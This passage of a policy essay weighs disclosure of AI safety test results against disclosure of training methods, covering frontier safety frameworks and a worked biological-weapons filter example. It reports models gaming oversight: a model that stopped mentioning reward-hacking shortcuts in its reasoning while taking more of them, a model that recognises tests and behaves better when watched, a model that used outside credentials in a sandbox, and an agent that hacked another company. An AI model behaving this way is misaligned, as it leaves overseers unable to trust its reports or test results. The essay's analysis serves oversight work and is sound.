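chance that a model is safe, given that it passed = sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

Suppose half of all models are safe, and that a safe model passes a test 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent. A regulator who sees a pass can be about 83 per cent sure that the model is safe. Now suppose developers train their models on cases like those in the test, which raises the unsafe models' chance of passing to 90 per cent without making them safer anywhere else. A regulator who sees a pass can now be only about 51 per cent sure that the model is safe, barely more than the 50 per cent before the test.

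These numbers are invented, but real scores have the same problem. A more precise score would not solve it, because the regulator needs some idea of q to interpret a pass, and q depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

### A penalty that hid the cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers, often with the help of another model, search this text for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that must pass ten checks might write one that only prints the ten expected answers. Models that do this often mention it in their reasoning, which makes it easier to catch.

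Developers can discourage shortcuts by lowering the model's grade for them during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during training, according to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

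A regulator who received only that figure would have thought the penalty had removed more than half of the cheating, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start and left 11 of them out of its written reasoning. A 26 per cent rise would bring the total to 126 in a similar batch at the end, with about 46 left out. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would then miss about four times as many shortcuts as before. The number of shortcuts mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80, much less than the number of cheating-related words did. This calculation is rough, because Google counted signs of cheating rather than confirmed cases, but it shows that the word count was a poor guide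 to how much the model cheated.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the penalty. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall in the other one. The evidence is limited, and the run was small and not part of any model that Google released. But the result is plausible, because penalising the reasoning discourages the model from mentioning shortcuts whether or not it stops taking them. Google uses the episode to explain why it does not normally penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

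This mitigation damaged the instrument for checking it, just as a chemical meant to clean a factory's smoke might also coat the sensor in the chimney. Measure 7.3 of the European Code gives a related example of a limitation, that training on bad behaviour may make that behaviour harder to spot. Google could discover the damage because it had records from throughout the training. An outsider with only the finished model would have found that it seldom wrote about cheating, and could have mistaken this for evidence that it seldom cheated.

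### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead when the model notices that it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

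Anthropic had noticed the same tendency. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models, and that Anthropic thought this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic had also put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, to see whether it would use passwords or files from outside. It used them in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Some of that improvement may exist only when the model suspects a test, and a regulator can't work out how much from the two percentages alone.

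Developers have begun to report on the problem themselves. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance.

Test results can mislead when a model is more likely to suspect it is being tested during tests than in ordinary use, and behaves better when it does. Suspicion is harmless if it doesn't change what the model does. It matters less if the model is just as suspicious in ordinary use, because the test is then still a fair sample of its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

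The effect on a score can be large. The rate of bad behaviour that testers measure is an average:

measured rate = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (rate when not suspicious)

Here a is the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test cases, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real conversations, the rate there will be 4.5 per cent, more than twenty times as high.

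In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK institute based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish three safeguards: audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigations after an incident. Models that recognise tests weaken audits most directly, so developers will have to rely more on monitoring. But monitoring often depends on the model's written reasoning, which a mistake like Google's can make less informative. A developer whose training weakened both audits and monitoring could publish excellent scores and still have little idea what its model was doing.

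### What 10,000 clean attempts prove

Suppose the developer in the nerve-agent example reports that testers tried 10,000 times to get the model's help and it refused every time. Under the 3/n bound from aviation software, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a user who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

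AI testers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can send a model millions of requests without waiting millions of hours. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million attempts would take about three million attempts without a failure, which is expensive but possible. Making the attempts resemble what real attackers will do is therefore usually a bigger problem than running enough of them.

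The bound assumes that the attempts are independent and representative. If the testers wrote 200 different requests and reworded each one 50 times, the model might treat all 50 versions alike. The test would then provide little more evidence than 200 attempts, and the upper limit would be 3 in 200, or 1.5 per cent. Small details of the setting can also affect the results. In one of Anthropic's honeypots, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

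Test recognition weakens the evidence in the same way. If the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of the 10,000 attempts, only the other 400 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit for that behaviour would be 3 in 400, or 0.75 per cent, which is 25 times the limit calculated from all 10,000 attempts. This is only an illustration, because the 96 per cent figure comes from a different kind of test. Still, a developer could easily report the number of attempts in which the model suspected nothing alongside the total.

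### Gaming without a cheat

A model is like Volkswagen's software if it behaves better when its input looks like a test. Some of the remedies are similar too. Like the EPA after the scandal, AI testers can make their tests harder to recognise, for example by using scenarios that look like ordinary work.

The comparison fails on intent because Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, while nobody at Google set out to hide shortcuts. A model can learn to recognise tests without its developer wanting it to, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns a good grade, including behaviour nobody asked for. The European fuel consumption test is a closer match, since some car makers may have exploited it without meaning to mislead anyone.

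This makes the AI problem harder to police. The EPA could charge Volkswagen with leaving out something it knew about, but an honest developer can't disclose a flaw it hasn't found. A developer that published a figure like Google's 61 per cent, sincerely believing that its model cheated less, might well fall under the good-faith exemption in California's law. Outsiders would also find the flaw harder to locate than the defeat device, which researchers could find in Volkswagen's code, because a language model has no line of code for recognising a test.

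A company under pressure to publish a good score could still deliberately game the test by training on similar cases. Its published score might look exactly like that of a company that had made an honest mistake. For a regulator interpreting the score, the motive matters less than what the training did.

### The case against relying on descriptions

A description of the training can mislead as well. In Anthropic's experiments, training a model on 10,000 examples of an AI resisting exactly this kind of temptation cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, while training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut it to about 1 per cent. An official who saw only descriptions of the two methods would probably trust the first one more.

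Specialists can't reliably make these predictions either. Kutasov and colleagues found several of their own results surprising. For example, adding descriptions of software tools to some training conversations improved the model's behaviour in the honeypots, even though the model never needed the tools. They say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, had a similar experience. It found that most of the safety-related properties of Google's Gemini models seemed to come from initial training on large amounts of text together with fine-tuning on example answers. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from grades on its own attempts, seemed to contribute less. The team had expected otherwise, and cautions that the finding may not hold for other companies' models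 or future versions of Gemini. If the people who work on a model can be wrong about which stage of training makes it safe, an official who reads a summary of those stages will be wrong more often than they are.

Details that sound trivial can also decide whether a method works. To produce its advice data, Anthropic had Claude draft each answer and then rewrite it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. "We trained the model to give ethical advice" would accurately describe both versions. In this case a test score would distinguish them immediately, while a written description would do so only if it were very detailed.

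A developer may also give a false description without lying. Until Google noticed its mistake, its engineers would presumably have described a penalty on shortcuts without mentioning the model's reasoning, because they did not know that the penalty affected it. To disclose its method accurately, a developer has to check what happened in training as well as what it planned.

Critics of method disclosure can therefore argue for better tests instead. Anthropic discovered the weakness of its test-like training by using held-out tests, which the training does not imitate. Outside organisations can also test models without developers disclosing their training methods. The security company Gray Swan publishes results for many models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary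 tasks. A French news report, *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, says the rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

This is a good argument for requiring outside tests, which might have caught both problems. For instance, testers who judged a model by what it did and ignored what it wrote could notice an increase in silent shortcuts. But outside tests don't remove the need to know something about the method. Keeping the questions private prevents a developer from copying them, but the developer can still write thousands of similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with its honeypots. Whether a test is really held out depends on what was in the training data, and usually only the developer knows that. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even when the test is private.

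A regulator needs much less than the full training recipe to interpret a score. It needs to know whether the developer trained on the test or on cases built to resemble it, and whether training penalised or rewarded the evidence that testers rely on, such as the model's written reasoning. An official could use those facts to decide which scores to discount and which further tests to request, without having to predict the model's behaviour from its training. For Anthropic's test-like training, one added sentence would have been enough: "We trained this model on thousands of scenarios similar to the ones in this test."

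## Box-ticking and ossification in AI safety reports

The largest AI companies already publish a good deal about safety, so outsiders can check whether they volunteer facts like that one. Besides safety frameworks, which set out policy for future models, developers now commonly publish a system card for each model, with test results and basic facts about its training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the risk from its current models is low, much as an oil company does in a safety case.

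### How much the frameworks specify

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a quotation and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

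| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for combining the best practice of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including mitigations | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies tended to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance. For the risk of losing control of a model, they mostly described open research questions. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. The developer in the nerve-agent example could satisfy a framework like this by promising appropriate safeguards before release. It would not have to name its refusal training or state a limit on how often that training may fail.

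The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. SaferAI, the researchers' own organisation, had helped to develop them from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had committed to, not what they did, so a company may do more than it promises. Much of the vagueness is still a choice, because a company that copied its peers' best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

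Vague frameworks make box-ticking hard to detect, because an outsider has little to compare with what the company does. They don't prove box-ticking, though, since the company may be doing safety work that the document barely mentions. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies as internal tools than to anyone trying to hold those companies to account.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of disclosure, also found gaps. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, as the researchers made several indicators stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The index covers much more than safety, so a low score may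 have little to do with mitigations.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looked at how 13 companies document the effects of their models after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review assessed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports against four practices, such as sharing usage data and reporting incidents. Partnership on AI found uneven progress and noted that companies increasingly share information privately.

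That shift makes it harder to assess the first reports under the new laws. European Model Reports go to the AI Office, so outside researchers can't score them. California's frameworks are public, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how detailed they should be among the choices the state makes as it begins to implement SB 53. So a company that files a thin framework today might be complying fully.

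### What companies say when they change a framework

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu (2026) tested in *Silent Revision* whether such explanations show readers what changed.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Companies had published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64 per cent of those changes, readers would not have learned this. In about half of those cases the account mentioned the general subject, and in the rest it gave no hint. Among changes to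 commitments on governance, security and mitigations, the share readers would not have learned about was 71 per cent.

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework described one threshold as AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research progress compared with 2020 to 2024. A later version dropped the figure and replaced the dates with "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic made 86 material changes in one revision, and its long explanation failed to identify 58 of them. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

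Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, but only 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who describe the changes may be proudest of what they added.

A language model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently. The model coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64 per cent figure is less certain than the finding about direction. The evidence on SB 53 is weaker still. The rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five afterwards. These are too few revisions to conclude that the law failed, though there is no sign that it helped.

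This is a mild form of box-ticking, because a company can explain a revision at length without telling readers what it revised. An easy remedy is to publish a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the one with 86 changes. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction.

### What METR found at Anthropic

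The most closely examined AI safety report so far is a 186-page report that Anthropic published in August 2026, covering February to July. One section dealt with how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to prepare safeguards for each new model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

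In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor".

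METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw both the public and private versions of the report. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic also gave it test scores for unreleased models, data on training and interviews with staff. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

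The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so a check for false statements would probably have passed it. But readers did not learn that the company was unsure whether the figure was above or below two. Because the threshold was two, that was the most useful fact in the section. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Its main analysis of test scores gave a speed-up of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and its staff did not all agree.

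Anthropic did not dispute the main finding. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the company can reach the threshold before its current models show the full speed-up.

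METR used its access to add facts that no reader of the public report could have found. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

METR's access gave the public a better-informed verdict, but the public must take much of it on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers speed up. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to verify.

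Outside reviews can be favorable as well as critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research by itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accounts for changes that Anthropic was expected to make to that report.

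There is also evidence that safety reports can be more than box-ticking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The company took eleven months to notice the gap, which led it to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. A bare statement that the company used classifiers would not have revealed the gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he had doubted that such reports were worthwhile but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to.

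Frameworks can also affect decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

### Three ways the rules could freeze

The example mitigations in the European Code could lead to ossification, because a cautious company might adopt exactly those to avoid criticism. To prevent this, the Code makes effectiveness the test for mitigations, allows methods that go beyond the state of the art, and encourages companies to show that an alternative works at least as well.

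There is little sign so far that companies are copying methods from the list, though they do copy legal language. Zhu found that Anthropic's separate compliance framework repeats SB 53's wording on revisions almost exactly and adds a changelog the law does not require. Scorecards could also become lists of what companies are expected to include, because a company that wants a higher score has a reason to add whatever the scorers look for. But the transparency index's researchers rewrote their indicators within about a year, which few legislatures could do.

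A threshold can also stop tracking the risk. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls this failure governance misspecification. Lawmakers often base a rule on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually tracks what they care about. If they draft carelessly or technology changes, the proxy stops working and the rule becomes useless or harmful. The article's AI examples include thresholds for computing power.

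If the computing needed to train an equally dangerous model halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, far below the threshold in the American laws but still above Europe's. After four years it would take about 6 × 10²⁴ and fall below both. The proxy can also fail by covering too much, since cheaper computing may bring many fairly harmless models above the thresholds.

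The Institute for Law & AI still prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures, because officials can verify the thresholds. It warns that without updates an entire law may soon stop covering its target, and that people should expect this by default. *Why context not compute is the key to AI governance*, in Tech Policy Press, objects more strongly, arguing that a small model in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one in a laboratory.

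Companies' own thresholds also become outdated. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. A company can replace such a test quickly, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons. But a company with this freedom can also move a threshold because it is about to cross it, and outsiders can tell this apart from a legitimate update only if the company explains the change.

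Published commitments might also discourage a company from changing its methods. Because California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, the developer has a reason not to commit to a technique it may want to replace. It could avoid this by describing its current methods without promising to keep them, but cautious lawyers may prefer that it describe nothing.

There is little sign that the frameworks have ossified. Companies revise them often, and the common complaint is that they loosen them too easily. Zhu found that 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If we also count 173 new commitments as changes, the share falls to just under half. Enforceable rules did not obviously cause the loosening, because the share was slightly higher before SB 53 took effect than after it. These figures cover what companies promise,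 so we can't tell from them whether engineers have kept using an old mitigation after finding a better one.

### What is different about AI

Few companies develop frontier models, so a properly staffed regulator could read every report closely, which should make box-ticking less likely. But having few companies also means there are few independent experts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) warns that qualified reviewers are scarce and that some have ties to the companies they would review. The Carnegie report on SB 53 illustrates how small the field is, as one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Having few companies also makes ossification somewhat more likely, because customers and officials can easily mistake one leading company's method for the standard.

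When safety methods change within months, written rules are more likely to ossify, and to do so faster than the rules on scrubbers did. Companies' own methods are less likely to freeze, because a developer that trains a new model every few months has frequent chances to change its mitigations. Rapid change also encourages box-ticking, because a description can be out of date soon after publication and a busy team may be tempted to reuse last year's text.

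Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but AI has no long accident record. This makes box-ticking more likely, because an empty report can go unchallenged for years, as the Nimrod's safety case did until the aircraft was lost. AI has begun to build such a record, however. X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI slowed its development of new models in August 2026, after an AI agent under test had hacked another company, Hugging Face. For now, the lack of major accidents probably makes ossification less likely, since lawmakers have not faced a disaster with one obvious remedy. That could change after the first major accident.

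Trade secrets make box-ticking more likely because they limit what outsiders can check. Factory owners and aircraft makers have secrets too, but a rival could use a good description of an AI training method without building a new plant. Secrecy can limit ossification, because a method that nobody publishes can't become the expected one, but it can also prolong it, because regulators and other companies will be slower to hear about a better method.

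Some details, such as how a filter works, could help attackers as well as competitors, whereas the thickness of an oil platform's blast wall is no help to someone trying to start a fire. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep some public descriptions short, but a less careful company can use the same reason to hide that it has little to describe. That reason is much weaker for a confidential report to a regulator. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for capabilities, usage, mitigations and governance, instead of treating a whole report as safe or dangerous to publish. Attackers also make it harder for a company's methods to ossify, because once they learn to defeat a filter, the company has to change it regardless of its framework.

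## Three ways to write the disclosure rule, with a worked example

Suppose a company has developed a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. To prevent this, the company runs a filter, a smaller AI model that checks each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. When the company releases the model, the law requires it to file an entry about the filter. The company and its figures are imaginary, but writing out the full entry shows what information each kind of disclosure would give an official.

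### One filter, three entries

A bare statement could be a single sentence:

> We assessed the risk that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and we put appropriate safeguards in place.

A lawyer could write this in a few minutes, and neither an attacker nor a competitor would learn anything from it. An official would learn almost as little. They could ask whether the company had done an assessment and had some safeguard, but a program that searched for ten forbidden words would count as a safeguard. Because nearly anything satisfies the rule, the company has no need to game it, though it can still pad the entry with ten pages about its commitment to safety. In California, however, a company that had done no assessment could face a penalty for the false statement.

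A results disclosure would contain test scores:

> A filter screens both requests and answers for help with biological weapons. Testers sent 4,000 dangerous requests, many of them disguised, and the filter blocked 3,960 (99 per cent). It also blocked 200 of 100,000 ordinary biology questions (0.2 per cent). An outside team spent 400 hours trying to get past the filter and found two ways, which we have closed.

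Officials can check these figures by sending the model new requests. They can also compare the filter with last year's version, or with another company's if both used the same test. The entry needs to include false alarms as well as blocked attacks, because a filter that blocked every question about biology would score 100 per cent on blocking attacks.

The false alarms also give the company a motive to cheat. Suppose users ask a million biology questions a day, ten of them dangerous. At the rates in the entry, the filter would stop nearly all of the ten, but it would also stop about 2,000 harmless questions, or 200 for every dangerous one. Customers would complain, so the company might set the filter strictly for the test and loosen it afterwards. It could also test with clumsy requests that any filter would catch, or train the filter on requests very similar to those in the test. As Anthropic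 found with its honeypots, a good score from that kind of training may not carry over to other cases.

Most of the cost is in the testing, because biologists and skilled attackers are expensive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) separates the cost of managing a risk properly from the cost of documenting it in a safety case, and the same distinction applies here. A company that already tests its filter well would pay only for the documentation, perhaps a few days' work, so the requirement would be expensive mainly for companies that had skipped the tests.

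The overall scores are fairly safe to publish. Scores for each topic or type of disguise would be more useful to officials, but they would also show attackers where the filter is weak. A description of the two loopholes could be dangerous even after the company had closed them, since other companies' filters might have the same ones.

A method disclosure would explain how the company built the filter:

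> The filter is a separate model that gives each request and answer a danger score from 0 to 1. We block anything above 0.6, both in tests and in use. We trained the filter on 60,000 examples. Biologists wrote 5,000 of them, and another AI model wrote the rest from a list of 30 topics. The same biologists wrote the test requests, but we removed any training example that closely matched a test request. The filter does not run for 12 vetted research institutes, which send about 5 per cent of our traffic. The filter works less well in some languages. We retrain it every month.

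Several of these sentences change what the scores mean. Because the same biologists wrote both the training examples and the test, the filter may have learned how they phrase things, and other people might get past it more often. If the exempt institutes sent dangerous requests at the same rate as everyone else, the filter would check only 95 per cent of dangerous requests and stop 99 per cent of those, or about 94 per cent overall, so six in a hundred would get through instead of one. Vetted institutes probably send fewer dangerous requests than other users, but anyone who stole a password from one of them would avoid the filter. The company could have left all this out of a results disclosure and still reported accurate numbers.

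An official can check much of the entry against other records, such as the biologists' contracts, the setting on the live system and the logs for exempt customers. They can also sample the training data. Suppose an official picks 300 of the 60,000 examples at random and finds none that closely resembles a test request. By the 3/n bound, the true share could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 600 examples, at 95 per cent confidence. A sample of 3,000 with no matches would reduce that to about 60 examples. The official would still have to confirm that the company had handed over the data it actually used.

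The company could pad a method disclosure with fifty pages about the design of the filter and put the exemption in a footnote. An honest company can also describe its method incorrectly, as Google would have done before it noticed where its penalty was falling. Writing the entry might take the engineers a few days if they kept good records, but it could take weeks if they had to reconstruct what they did a year ago.

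This entry also exposes the most. The blocking score, the topics and the languages in which the filter is weak would all help an attacker, and a competitor could save time by copying how the company produced its examples. But one of the most useful facts in the entry, that the same biologists wrote the training data and the test, wouldn't enable anyone to break the filter. Officials would still need the scores, because another company could follow the same steps and end up with a poor filter.

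### When a detailed form pays for itself

A regulator could write a form that asks for each of these facts by name. Or it could require "an adequate description" and decide what is adequate when the entries arrive. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an article in law and economics, compares laws whose content officials settle in advance with laws whose content they settle only after people have acted. Settling the content in advance costs more at the start, because somebody has to work out what the law should require. Leaving it until later costs more each time, because every company has to guess what the law means and every official has to decide whether it guessed right. So a detailed rule is worth writing if people will use it often enough:

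number of filings before the rule goes out of date × saving per filing > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a detailed form costs $3 million to develop and a broad duty costs $1 million. Under the broad duty, each filing costs the company and the regulator a combined $150,000, mostly for lawyers and meetings. With the form, each filing costs them $50,000. The form saves $100,000 per filing, so it has to last for 20 filings to recover the extra $2 million.

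If eight developers each release three models a year, they make 24 filings a year, and the form pays for itself in ten months. Over three years it would save $7.2 million, a net gain of $5.2 million. But if filters change so much that the form is useless after six months, it will have been used for only 12 filings and lost $800,000. A form for a thousand factories would recover its cost almost immediately, even if it had to change every year. The small number of frontier developers is therefore a reason to avoid detailed rules, at least on cost.

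The calculation is more useful if we apply it to one question at a time. "How many dangerous requests did you test, and how many got through?" will probably make sense for as long as companies test their models, but "Above what score does the filter block a request?" will stop making sense once filters no longer produce a single score. A regulator could put the lasting questions in the rule and the others in guidance that it can change in a few weeks.

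Kaplow also separates when officials settle a law's content from how complicated the law is. A rule written in advance can be short, such as a duty to report the share of attacks that got through. An official who judges each entry afterwards might apply a long, complicated set of tests that no company has seen.

The figures leave out the harm a bad filter could do. If the detailed form made officials notice one serious gap they would otherwise have missed, that could be worth far more than the savings on lawyers. The form could also lead officials to miss such a gap, if companies answered its questions and disclosed nothing else.

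### Leaving the method to the developer

Most researchers who have written about this choice think it is too early for governments to tell developers how to build their mitigations. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers complied, and governments would replace principles with rules as good practice emerged. By the calculation above, a rule becomes more worthwhile once the methods it describes stop changing every few months.

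Their main argument is that officials can judge a safety measure more easily than design one. An official who could not build a biological weapons filter could still see from the method entry that 5 per cent of traffic bypasses it.

Schuett and colleagues think some requirements should be broader than others, and they suggest how specific the rules should be for each of nine safety practices. To prevent misuse, they would set objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and leave the technique open because the most effective techniques are likely to change. For reporting, they think requirements should already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know and companies have a reason to withhold information to protect their intellectual property.

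The plan depends heavily on the regulator. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators know much less than developers, but can already judge many safety practices or will soon be able to. If regulators take ten years to develop that ability, broad principles will amount to self-regulation in the meantime. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. They are also unsure which approach suits companies whose interests differ from the public's, because a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule. Rules also don't always become more specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, and the FAA did something similar with Part 23.

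Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases. They list conditions under which a safety case works better than precise rules:

- Experts don't know which precise actions would reduce the risk enough.
- Rules are hard to change once they exist.
- Developers know much more than regulators.
- The activity is very dangerous.
- The rule covers few companies, and they can afford the work.

They think frontier AI is likely to meet most of these conditions, though they call high risk only "possible" because experts disagree about it. The short list of companies made a detailed form harder to justify, but it makes safety cases easier to justify because officials can read each case properly.

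In a safety case, the filter company would have to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. It might claim that the filter stops nearly all dangerous requests, that the company would notice anyone who kept trying, and that the 12 institutes can be trusted. It would need evidence for each claim, and an official could reject the argument if any claim was weak. After release, the company would compare the filter's real performance with its estimate and revise the case if the two differed.

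A safety case for a weaker model can rest on test results showing that the model lacks the knowledge to help anyone make a weapon. For a model that has that knowledge, the company has to argue that its safeguards work, which is harder to show. Because models may behave differently in tests, Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases may eventually need evidence from inside the model or from its training. This is an argument for disclosing methods, even though Buhl and colleagues want to let companies choose their own.

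The main weakness of a safety case is that somebody has to judge it. Buhl and colleagues point out that a bad case may pass, that officials have more room to favour a company, and that outsiders may struggle to follow a long and partly secret document. They think it is unclear whether safety cases are easier or harder to game than rules. Their sketch of a case treats a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable. The filter company could not show by testing that its risk was below that level, just as Boeing could not test its software for a billion hours.

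Buhl and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods for writing them are more robust. They still want developers to start writing them now, because people will improve the methods by using them. To give officials experience, a government could begin by requiring companies to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to block a release.

Coglianese and Crum reach a similar position, but they start from the argument that AI is too varied, and changes too quickly, for any fixed set of rules to cover. They would make each company document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, and manage those risks continuously. The duties would be heavier where the system could do more damage or had caused trouble before. A company whose filter had already failed might have to disclose more test results, or get the regulator's approval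 for its plan.

The argument from variety is weaker for a rule about frontier models. Coglianese and Crum take their examples from self-driving cars, social media, hiring software and cancer screening, but a biological weapons filter does much the same job at every company that has one. They accept narrow prescriptive rules for well-understood problems, such as a rule requiring a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm themselves.

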